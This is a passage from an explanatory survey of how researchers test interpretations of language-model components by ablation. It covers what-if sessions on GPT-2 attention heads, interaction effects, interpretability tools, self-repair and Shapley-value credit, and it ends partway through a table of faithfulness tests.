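Once the surviving components have labels, a user can test the labels with what-if questions, such as "What would the model answer without this head?" or "What if this head carried the names from another sentence?" To answer them, the user switches components off or on, or replaces their values, and checks how the output changes. If a head copies the indirect object's name into the answer, switching that head off should lower the model's score for "John" relative to "Mary".

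A careful session has these steps:

1. Write down the expected change, including its direction, its rough size and the result that would count against the label.
2. Switch the component off, using a replacement value chosen in advance.
3. Read the measure, such as the logit difference.
4. Repeat the test on reworded prompts.
5. Do the same to random components of the same kind in the same layer, and compare.
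6. Scale the component gradually instead of only switching it on or off.
7. Switch components off in pairs.
8. Restore everything and check that the original output returns.

Writing the prediction down before the test matters because people can make almost any result fit a label afterwards. For instance, if the lead of "John" grows when the head is off, someone could decide that the head's role was to keep the model from being too confident.

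*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) features Weightpedia, a project by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim with an especially strict standard for predictions. They want to understand each weight in a small model of Python code well enough to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. They set single weights to zero and measure the divergence across many samples. So far they have published only initial case studies.

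### A session on the apple sentence

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain head in GPT-2 small copies the indirect object's name. She predicts that replacing its output with a mean over similar sentences will lower the logit difference by at least 1, and by much more than replacing other heads in its layer. She then gets these invented results:

| Test | Logit difference | How much more probable "John" is than "Mary" |
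|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 | 20 times |
| Chosen head off | 1.2 | 3.3 times |
| Random head of the same layer off (average) | 2.9 | 18 times |
| Chosen head at half strength | 2.5 | 12 times |
| Head B off | 2.7 | 15 times |
| Chosen head and head B off | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| Everything restored | 3.0 | 20 times |

Switching off the chosen head lowers the logit difference by 1.8, compared with an average of 0.1 for the other 11 heads in the layer. The average would also be 0.1 if one of those 11 lowered the difference by 1.1 and the rest had no effect. With so few heads, it is better to test all of them and list the results. Even if the chosen head has the largest effect, a head picked at random would have the largest effect one time in 12. A layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so the same comparison can be much more convincing for a neuron.

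The random components used for comparison should come from the same layer as the chosen head, because changes in early layers pass through more of the model and may do more damage. They should also have outputs of similar size. Otherwise, the chosen head might stand out only because it adds more to the residual stream.

Suppose the researcher then tries ten rewordings. The logit difference falls by 1.5 to 2.0 on eight of them, but by only 0.2 on the other two, which mention three people. She should report both exceptions and limit her explanation to sentences with two people.

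Half strength means a value halfway between the head's normal output and the replacement. The logit difference at half strength is 2.5, not the 2.1 it would be if the effect were proportional to strength, so most of the fall comes in the second half of the range. A smooth curve like this is easier to trust than one that rises and then drops sharply, because a sharp drop may mean that the replacement puts the model into an abnormal state. Intermediate values can be abnormal too, just as the mean can be abnormal for a neuron that normally takes only two values.

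Restoring the head checks that the software is working correctly. Each switch is a piece of code attached to the model, and one left active by mistake would affect every later test.

These results support only the claim that, on two-person sentences like this one and with this replacement, the strength of the preference for "John" depends much more on the chosen head than on a typical head in its layer. "John" still has the higher logit without the head, so the head isn't necessary for the choice between the two names. The fall of 1.8 out of 3.0 also doesn't mean that the head supplies 60% of the decision, because the effects of different heads don't simply add up. A small fall wouldn't prove that a head is unimportant either, since later components may make up for its loss (self-repair).

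The results also don't confirm that the head copies names. A head that reduced later heads' attention to "Mary" could cause the same fall. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher could insert the head's output from a sentence whose indirect object is "Gary". The logit of "Gary" should rise if the head copies names, but there is no reason to expect a rise if the head only suppresses "Mary".

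### Switching several parts together

The last two ablations in the table show why it is worth testing pairs. Head B lowers the logit difference by only 0.3 alone, but by 1.1 when the chosen head is already off. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

$$2.9 - 1.8 - 0.3 = 0.8$$

A positive interaction suggests the two heads can partly stand in for each other, while a negative one suggests they work in sequence. For example, if head B affected the answer only by passing information to the chosen head, removing both would lower the logit difference by 1.8, and the interaction would be −0.3. Kadem and Zheng point out that common faithfulness criteria assume removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, which is often false for attention heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, but a subnetwork of 26 heads has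 only 325, few enough to test them all.

Larger groups have too many combinations to test them all. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a small group of neurons that changes the model's behaviour when adjusted together. Its neurons are the individual numbers in the attention heads' outputs, unlike the feed-forward neurons in earlier sections. Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 of these attention neurons.

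The method adds to neurons' activations rather than removing them. Given ten examples of countries and their capitals followed by "Ecuador", a model can answer "Quito", but it rarely does so without the examples. Ernst and colleagues measured how much each neuron's average activation differed between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none. They then added scaled versions of these differences to a few neurons at the last token, to make the model do the task without examples. They repeatedly adjusted which neurons to change and by how much.

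Changing 64 neurons raised Llama's average accuracy from 2% to 89% on six tasks where the answer isn't in the prompt, such as naming a capital or translating a word into French. On six other tasks, such as picking the fruit from a list of three words, accuracy rose from 28% to 98%. Results were similar for Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

Estimating each neuron's effect separately worked less well. When Ernst and colleagues chose the 64 neurons with the highest estimated effects and scaled them all by the same factor, Llama's accuracy on the first six tasks was 66% instead of 89%, and Qwen's was 53% instead of 87%. They also tested some of Llama's 16 top-ranked neurons for French translation one at a time. Some lowered the logit of the right answer, and the effect often wasn't proportional to the strength of the change. When they tested neurons in pairs, the best result came from using a different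 strength for each neuron.

Interactions like these arise whenever a model multiplies activations together, as it does in attention. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a model that copies its input $x$ along two paths and multiplies the copies, so that the output is $x^2$. Add $\delta_1$ to the input before it splits and $\delta_2$ to one of the paths. The change in the output is

$$(x+\delta_1+\delta_2)(x+\delta_1) - x^2 = \underbrace{(2x\delta_1+\delta_1^2)}_{\text{first change alone}} + \underbrace{x\delta_2}_{\text{second change alone}} + \underbrace{\delta_1\delta_2}_{\text{interaction}}$$

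If $x=3$, $\delta_1=1$ and $\delta_2=2$, the separate effects are 7 and 6, but the joint effect is 15, which is 2 more than their sum. The search accounts for this difference by re-estimating the effect of each change after making the others.

Spreading the changes across layers helped most when few neurons were changed. Changing neurons in a single layer could also work with 64 or more neurons, but accuracy was substantially lower with fewer. Ernst and colleagues tried only one layer for this comparison, a third of the way through the model, so another layer might have done better. Still, a what-if test limited to one layer can miss a small group of neurons that works across several.

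The experiment shows that the chosen neurons can trigger a task, but not that the model relies on them when it learns the task from examples. Ablating the same neurons while the ten examples are in the prompt would test this more directly. If accuracy stayed high, the model would have another way to do the task.

Another of their experiments shows why a session should include unrelated prompts. They changed 256 neurons at a time to bring a concept into text written by Gemma 2 9B, then examined 150 concepts for which this had worked well. The same 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the interventions, even though the concepts ranged from grammar to subject matter. These neurons probably have a general role in producing text. Someone who tested one of them on a single concept could easily mislabel it as a neuron for that concept.

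### Trying many switches and reporting one

When each test takes a few seconds, it is easy to try dozens of switches and remember only the one that worked. Suppose that 5% of switches with no real connection to a question would still produce the expected change. The chance that at least one of 20 such switches does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

and among 144 of them, about seven would. A researcher can also make many attempts with a single head. Three replacement values, two measures and five strengths give 30 versions of the same test.

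An ablation that changes the output on one prompt may have no effect on others, because the change may depend on that particular prompt. Repeating the test on the same prompt won't reveal this, since the same ablation gives the same output each time.

The best protection is to choose the switch on one set of prompts and test it on another. Ernst and colleagues split each task's examples in half, ran their search ten times from different starting points on one half, and reported accuracy on the other. The researcher should also say how many switches she tried, and try the same number of random components. If she picked the best of 50 neurons, she should compare it with the best of 50 random neurons, not the average one.

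The same study shows how much results can depend on where researchers intervene. Ernst and colleagues compared their method with function vectors, an older technique that adds one fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer. On Llama's first six tasks, function vectors averaged 36% accuracy at a fixed layer and 57% at the best layer for each task. Ernst and colleagues report both figures, which lets readers see how much the method depended on finding the right layer.

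### Tools that only display

Many tools for studying attention heads show what a model does without letting the user switch anything off. In *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) present a tool that displays heads as a heatmap coloured by importance, along with the words each head attends to and estimates of how much each input word affected the output. In one of three case studies, a user found that only a few heads mattered much in a model that translates English into Chinese. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that the other heads might be suitable for pruning, but a user would need other software to test this.

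*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 that starts from a single prediction and draws a graph of the connections that seem to have contributed most to it. Clicking on a connection shows the heads responsible, and clicking on a feed-forward layer shows the neurons that contributed most. The tool estimates importance by tracing contributions back through one run, which Tufanov and colleagues say is about 100 times faster than replacing components one by one. The graph is therefore a good source of predictions about what switching off a part would do, but those predictions still need testing.

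*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that shows how an attention head behaves across a broad range of text. This helps with labelling heads, because a head often does more than a narrow task suggests. For example, Luger and colleagues had previously studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps measure the width of a line of text. In *HeadVis*, they found that it also links the parts of long words and of years, such as the "1" and "776" in 1776. A label based on line widths alone would lead to wrong predictions about a sentence containing a date.

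The what-if tests in HeadVis change the text and leave the model unchanged. In one of Luger and colleagues' examples, a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". They suspected that the head detects places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as this idea predicts. They then tried the other 51 African countries and got a median of 0.27. Zambia gave a lower value than most, which supports their idea, but a typical replacement also removed more than two-thirds of the attention, so much of the fall wasn't specific to Zambia. The test measures where the head attends, so it can't show whether the head affects the next word. Anthropic's open-source release doesn't include the option to type in new text.

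### Tools that let users intervene

*T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) is one of the closest matches to the session above. It shows a model's heads in a grid, with an importance score for each. The user selects an example, clicks an icon to prune a head and sees how the model's behaviour on that example changes. Other visual tools help users choose which of BERT's heads to prune, but mainly to make the model smaller.

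Newer public tools mostly work with features rather than heads. In May, Anthropic (2025) released software for drawing attribution graphs, which show some of the steps between a prompt and the model's answer. The steps are features from transcoders, separate networks trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. The website Neuronpedia hosts an interface that requires no programming.

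In *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the user intervenes on a feature by specifying its layer, its position in the text, its number and a new value. Setting the value to zero switches the feature off. For example, the user can set feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5 at one word of "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The software then returns the new logits and the new values of the other features.

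The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they often don't show why a head attended to a particular word. They also contain "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce and which nobody can label. A newer type of graph on Neuronpedia, available for Qwen3-1.7B since April 2026, adds features for attention.

In August 2025, Neuronpedia added a way to turn features up or down directly from a graph. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates this with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The expected steps are from Dallas to Texas, then to its capital, Austin. Turning down the "capital" features changed the answer to "Texas", and turning down the "Texas" features changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a "California" feature gave "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues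 got similar results with groups of neurons.

Lin calls the first two results fairly strong evidence for the expected steps but not proof. They are more informative than just losing the right answer, because each wrong answer fits the step that was disturbed. But the user chooses the features, positions and strength, and could keep adjusting them until the expected word appears. The demonstration also has no comparison with random features.

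An interactive session is practical only if each test is quick. Ablating a head is fast enough, but the most accurate version of SPADE takes many minutes per picture. A tool could use a slow method to find the subnetwork in advance and then let the user switch its parts off quickly.

### Whether the tools help people understand a model

There is little evidence that these tools improve people's understanding. Li, Xiao and colleagues held a focus group with 20 language researchers, who saw a presentation and a demonstration of T3-Vis. Many liked the display of attention, while some worried that reducing the model's internal states to a two-dimensional chart loses information. A few wanted to try the tool on their own data. The study had no comparison group and did not measure what the participants learned.

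*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more rigorous study with 61 non-experts. PatchLens is a browser tool that shows a model's internal state at each word and layer. The user drags a state from one sentence into the same layer of a similar sentence, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of", to see whether the answer changes from "Rome". The researchers compared it with another teaching tool, Transformer Explainer, using separate groups of people. The results were inconclusive on how much participants knew afterwards.

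Neither study shows that switching off parts of a model helps people predict its answers. How well people can predict them is called simulatability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) estimates it by training a second model, in place of a person, to predict the original's answers. The second model is trained once with explanations and once without, and the estimate is the difference in accuracy. If it predicts 70% of the answers with explanations and 62% without, the explanations raise accuracy by 8 percentage points. This is a quick way to compare explanations, but a trained model may benefit from details that a person would ignore.

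*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes a study of 28 student volunteers that used explanations written by the models themselves. A similar study could test a pruning tool. One group would switch heads off and on, while another would see the same heads and importance scores but could not change anything. Both groups would then predict the model's answers to new prompts and the effects of ablations they had not seen. If the first group did no better, the study would provide no evidence that switching heads off helps users predict the model's behavior more than the display alone.

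## When removal credits the wrong parts

Removing a component shows how well the rest of the model performs without it. This isn't the same as how much the component contributes in a normal run, even if the replacement value deletes the component's information and adds nothing false. Other components may perform the same function, compensate when it is missing, or be useless without it.

### Credit for two heads

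A hypothetical model has two attention heads, A and B, and scores 1 when it answers "John" and 0 otherwise. In one version, either head is enough for the model to answer "John", and in the other it needs both.

| | Either head is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing B | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two costs | 0 | 2 |
| Cost of removing both together | 1 | 1 |
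| Interaction (joint cost minus the sum) | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each head | ½ | ½ |

When either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, removing them one at a time makes both look useless. If the model needs both heads, each one gets credit for the whole answer, so their credits add up to 2 instead of 1.

Shapley values make the credits add up. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide winnings among the players of a cooperative game. To compute them here, remove the heads in every possible order, note what each removal costs when its turn comes, and average. If either head is enough, the head that goes first costs 0 and the other costs 1. If the model needs both, the head that goes first costs 1 and the other costs 0. Each head goes first in one of the two orders, so its average is ½ in both versions of the model. For a set $N$ of $n$ components, the formula is

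$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when only the components in $S$ are running.

Shapley values add up to the correct total, but they give two redundant heads the same credit as two heads that depend on each other. Removing head A changes the answer if both heads are needed but not if either is enough, yet its Shapley value is ½ in both cases. Integrated gradients had the same problem with the product of two neurons.

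The interaction separates the two cases, so reporting the effects of removing each head alone and both together is more informative than reporting any one number per head. But testing pairs isn't always enough. If any one of three heads can produce the answer, removing one or two of them has no effect, and the redundancy appears only when all three are removed.

### How self-repair hides a contribution

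The final residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can calculate how much one head's output adds directly to the logit difference, apart from its effects on later components. Say that head A adds 3.0 directly. When A is off, a later head, B, contributes 2.0 more than before. The logit difference then falls by only 1.0, a third of what A was adding. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution:

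$$-1.0 - (-3.0) = 2.0$$

They use the logit of the correct next token, but the same subtraction works for a logit difference.

Two quite different models could produce these numbers. In one, B is a backup that does nothing until A is removed. In the other, B normally subtracts 2.0 in response to A's signal and stops when the signal disappears.

| | B is a backup | B is a brake |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution of A, normal run | 3.0 | 3.0 |
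| Direct contribution of B, normal run | 0 | −2.0 |
| Logit difference, normal run | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Logit difference, A off | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logit difference, B off | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Logit difference, both off | 0 | 0 |

Switching off A lowers the logit difference by 1.0 in both models, and the interaction is 2.0 in both. If B is a backup, this drop misses two-thirds of what A did for the answer. If B is a brake, the drop equals what A and B together added to the normal answer, so it is a fair measure of the pair but not of A alone. The researcher can tell the two cases apart by switching off only B, which changes nothing if B is a backup and raises the logit difference by 2.0 if it is a brake.

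### The first evidence

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while studying the indirect-object task. Three heads in GPT-2 small, called name mover heads, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. To the researchers' surprise, knocking out all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. They looked for heads that had begun to affect the output directly, picked the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name mover heads. In normal runs, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one copied the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

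Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and got a somewhat larger fall of 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause, since it rewards redundancy. However, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They compared this with how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with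 its output on other prompts.

Ablating a layer should lower the top answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, because it also removes information that later layers use. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In the examples studied closely, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, and some feed-forward layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. Both changes seemed to compensate for the ablated layer.

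Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues made the drastic change of removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the effect over a million tokens. They then repeated the test in other models, looking at the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most. For many heads in later layers, removing the head affected the output less than its direct contribution implied. Averaged over tokens, the repair was rarely complete, and it varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the logit of the correct word rose when a helpful head was removed.

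The conclusion is fairly reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which heads belong in a subnetwork. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so a head will usually still stand out even if other parts of the model compensate for its removal and halve its measured effect. Removal is more likely to miss heads near the cut-off and heads whose loss is fully compensated. Compensation also distorts an explanation that gives each head a percentage of the credit much more than one that only lists the heads.

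### Normalisation

Some self-repair happens without any other component responding. Before a model turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a scaling factor $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct token's logit, when no later head or feed-forward layer responds, as

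$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. For example, if the logit is 12, the head was adding 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the change is

$$0.02 \times 12 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.27$$

The 2% shrinkage makes up for nearly half of the loss. The effect is much smaller for a logit difference, because normalisation magnifies a smaller number. With a logit difference of 3.5 instead of a logit of 12, the change would be −0.44, so normalisation would make up for only 0.06 of the 0.5.

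Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, on average across many layers. They limited each token's figure to between 0% and 100% before averaging, and treat the result as a rough indication. The effect also depends on the replacement value. For one head in a small Pythia model, zero ablation reduced the scaling factor on every token they examined, mean ablation on 98.75% of tokens, and resample ablation on 90.66%.

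Normalisation plays a smaller role in newer studies of particular tasks. Gong and colleagues kept the scaling factors at their normal values while removing the name movers, and the importance of the backup heads still grew about 80% as much as when the factors could change. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL on indirect-object sentences and found that normalisation supplied about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair. They measured a logit difference, while Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of a single token, which probably explains part of the gap between their results.

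### Backups or brakes

It is harder to tell whether other components take over lost work or just stop opposing it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict. With the name movers removed, these heads have less to suppress. They accounted for 39% of the self-repair on the indirect-object task, and the backup heads worked by a different mechanism. Rushing and Nanda found feed-forward neurons that also suppress predictions. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for 10% or more of a head's contribution. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt.

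Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for layers that oppose each other in normal runs, without ablation. They compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2. At that value, if the two vectors have the same length, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The later layer also corrected more when the earlier layer's contribution was stronger. If the earlier layer is removed, that correction should shrink, and a researcher would record the change as self-repair. But they did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

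The strongest claim for brakes comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that self-repair is always the release of an influence that was there before the ablation. An on-off test can't show this, because it compares only two states, so they turned the signal down gradually. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later units supported the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

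$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A part that switches on only when the signal is quite weak should contribute the same amount until that point, then suddenly more. If a part instead responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution changes along a straight line as the signal weakens. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning that they supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two values in between, depending on the model. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes the researchers checked.

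This is good evidence that these units don't switch on only after a removal, but weaker evidence that all self-repair comes from units that normally oppose the answer. Ahmad and colleagues call any unit with a negative slope a "counterweight", but a backup can have a negative slope too. With $\text{own}=1$ and $\gamma=-1$, a unit behaves like a backup, contributing 0 in a normal run and 1 when the signal is gone. They report that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's indirect-object subnetwork are counterweights, but that alone doesn't show whether those heads oppose the right name in normal runs. Gong and colleagues report that the eight backup heads together added 0.57 to the logit difference before anyone removed the name movers, so as a group they were neither idle nor working against the answer.

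Ahmad and colleagues also selected units in a way that favoured brakes, choosing those whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". They acknowledge that the ratio of 52 to 16 is specific to that choice. They tested one task, read at a single token.

In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found both backups and brakes. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from suppression heads, identified by two-sided evidence, that subtracted less than in a normal run. Another 0.51 came from all the remaining heads and feed-forward layers. This second figure is only a rough upper limit for backups, because it is a net total and negative contributions could offset some of their effect. It also includes any unidentified brakes, such as the neurons that Rushing and Nanda describe.

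Self-repair also happens when heads are damaged but left running, so it isn't just a reaction to the artificial step of switching a head off. Gupta and colleagues damaged ten heads by storing their weights at very low precision in the smallest Pythia model they studied, which has 410 million parameters. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

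### Larger models

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models of different sizes. In each model, they zeroed heads that copy the right name until the direct loss was roughly 0.8 logits. They chose the heads and the amount of damage on 1,000 sentences and measured the results on 2,000 others. To see what the backups did, they repeated the ablation with the most responsive heads frozen at their outputs from a normal run. In a further test, they froze the suppression heads as well.

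| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

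In the three smaller models, the logit difference rose slightly after the ablation, so a researcher who trusted the measured effect would conclude that the heads were useless or mildly harmful. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the logit difference fell by about two-thirds of the lost contribution. One reason is that this model had less suppression to reduce. In normal runs, its suppression heads subtracted about 0.2 logits, compared with about 1.1 in the smallest model.

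Backups remain active in the largest model, where freezing them raised the fall from 0.58 to 0.88. There are also more of them, with 34 heads needed to cover 90% of the positive response, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. Single removals may therefore be more accurate in larger models, but finding all the backups takes more work.

When both groups of heads were frozen in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the logit difference fell by twice as much as the ablated heads had contributed, so freezing itself must have caused some of the drop. The trend comes from a single task with templated sentences, and even the largest model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

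### Removing parts together

The most direct remedy is to remove the suspected backups along with the main component, but they are hard to find. A perfect backup has no effect in normal runs, and Gong and colleagues prove that its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it can all be identical to those of a component that never does anything. No importance score computed for each component separately in the intact model can distinguish such a backup from the inactive component.

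Conditional co-ablation measures each candidate's effect twice, once with the main heads running and once with them off, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, where the main heads are the three name movers, testing the other 141 heads takes 284 runs per prompt, two for each candidate and two shared by all of them. Testing every combination of candidates would be impossible, but the growth in a head's effect includes its interactions of every order with the main heads. If removing a head has an effect of 0.1 in the normal model and 0.6 without the name movers, the extra 0.5 is the sum of its interactions with one, two or all three of them.

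Gong and colleagues checked the ranking against the eight known backup heads. The chance that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head was 94%, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. It was 76% when they ranked heads only by their effect after the removal, because that effect includes importance the heads already had. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that were at similar depths and whose removal did similar damage. Their method's figure fell to 40%, so it was responding to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

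They also froze the eight highest-ranked heads and removed the name movers again. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight heads, although the results for random sets varied a lot. This confirms that the chosen heads did much of the repair.

Results were weaker on twelve further tests covering four kinds of head. The ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven of them, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs to know the main heads in advance. Self-repair can hide those heads from an ordinary ablation, so it is safer to measure each head's direct contribution as well. A head that contributes directly but whose removal has little effect is a good place to look first for backups or brakes.

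### Estimating Shapley values and interactions

Shapley values average a head's effect over many combinations of heads, so researchers don't have to identify the main heads. Calculating them exactly for a subnetwork of 26 heads requires running all 2^26 combinations, about 67 million runs per prompt. Researchers instead sample random orders of removal, each of which takes 26 runs. A thousand orders would take 26,000 runs, compared with 26 for removing each head once. If the effect of removing a head varies across orders with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the error in its average would be about 0.02 logits. Ghorbani and Zou applied Shapley values to single neurons in 2020.

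A backup that looks useless in the intact model gets credit this way, because some orders remove it after the heads it replaces. In the earlier table, B's Shapley value is 1.0 if it is a backup and −1.0 if it is a brake, while A's is 2.0 in both models. But A's value averages two situations, one of which never occurs in a normal run. The calculation also depends on runs with most of the heads off, where distribution shift is likely to be severe.

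Other methods try to recover the interactions themselves. A subnetwork of 26 heads contains 2,600 triples, eight times as many as pairs, and the numbers keep growing for larger groups. The hope is that only a few of these interactions matter. If so, a researcher can run the model under a limited number of masks and look for a short formula that reproduces the outputs, such as

$$m \approx 0.2 + 1.5\,x_A + 1.5\,x_B - 1.4\,x_A x_B$$

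where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are 1 for a head that is on and 0 for a head that is off. In this invented example, either head adds 1.5 alone, but the two together add only 1.6, so they are largely redundant.

*SPEX* (2025) uses this approach for parts of the input. Methods that check every possible interaction become far too slow as the number of parts grows, while SPEX can work with a fixed number of masks. In one test on a text of 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences that people had marked as relevant. On long inputs, its formulas matched the model's outputs much better than those from methods that score each part separately.

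*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by a factor of ten. It relies on the observation that when three parts interact, the smaller groups among them usually do too. The method fits a series of small decision trees to the model's outputs under different masks, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and reads the important interactions from the trees. Its formulas reproduced the outputs 20% more faithfully than separate scores did. The researchers also applied it to attention heads on a question-answering task and found interactions within and between layers. Accounting for these interactions let them prune more heads than separate scores did.

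When three heads can each do the whole job, removing one or two of them from the intact model doesn't change the score, but random masks can still reveal them. If each head is off half the time, any given head's two backups are both off in a quarter of the masks, and in those masks the full score depends on that head. Its average effect is therefore ¼ of the full score. But these masks also switch off half of everything else under study, so the resulting formula describes a heavily damaged model. The researcher should check its predictions against runs that remove fewer components.

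### A part whose loss breaks one function

Even perfect measurements of every removal wouldn't show what each part does. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) illustrates this with a researcher who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. All the computers that can't display a picture have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how the card produces a picture.

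Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did a similar experiment on a real design. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Atari Video Game System, and treated three games as its behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then disabled one transistor at a time and checked which games would still run. Some transistors stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about processors might have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

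The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and any program can use them, so none is specific to a single game. A part with a general job can still be critical to only one of the games tested. For instance, if a transistor matters only when a sum is unusually large, and only Donkey Kong produces sums that large, then removing it will break only Donkey Kong. Adding a fourth game to the test might have made the same transistor look important for two.

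It is easy to make the same mistake with induction heads in GPT-2 small. Induction heads help a model continue a sequence that it has seen before. After "A B … A", they raise the probability of "B". Wang and colleagues found that two of them also help with indirect objects by signalling where the repeated name first appeared. Someone who tested these heads only on sentences like the apple sentence could call them "indirect-object heads", and the ablation results would seem to support that name. Testing them on random repeated sequences as well would show that they have a more general function, which is also useful for the indirect-object task.

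## Checking that the explanation is faithful

A subnetwork can give the full model's answer without being how the full model reaches it. What-if tests check the labels on particular parts. These six tests check the subnetwork as a whole:

| Test | What the researcher does | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Ablates everything outside the subnetwork | The kept parts can produce the decision by themselves, with this replacement value |
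| Necessity | Ablates the subnetwork and leaves the rest running | The rest of the model can't produce the decision without it |
| Minimality | Removes each kept part in turn | Every part makes a difference |
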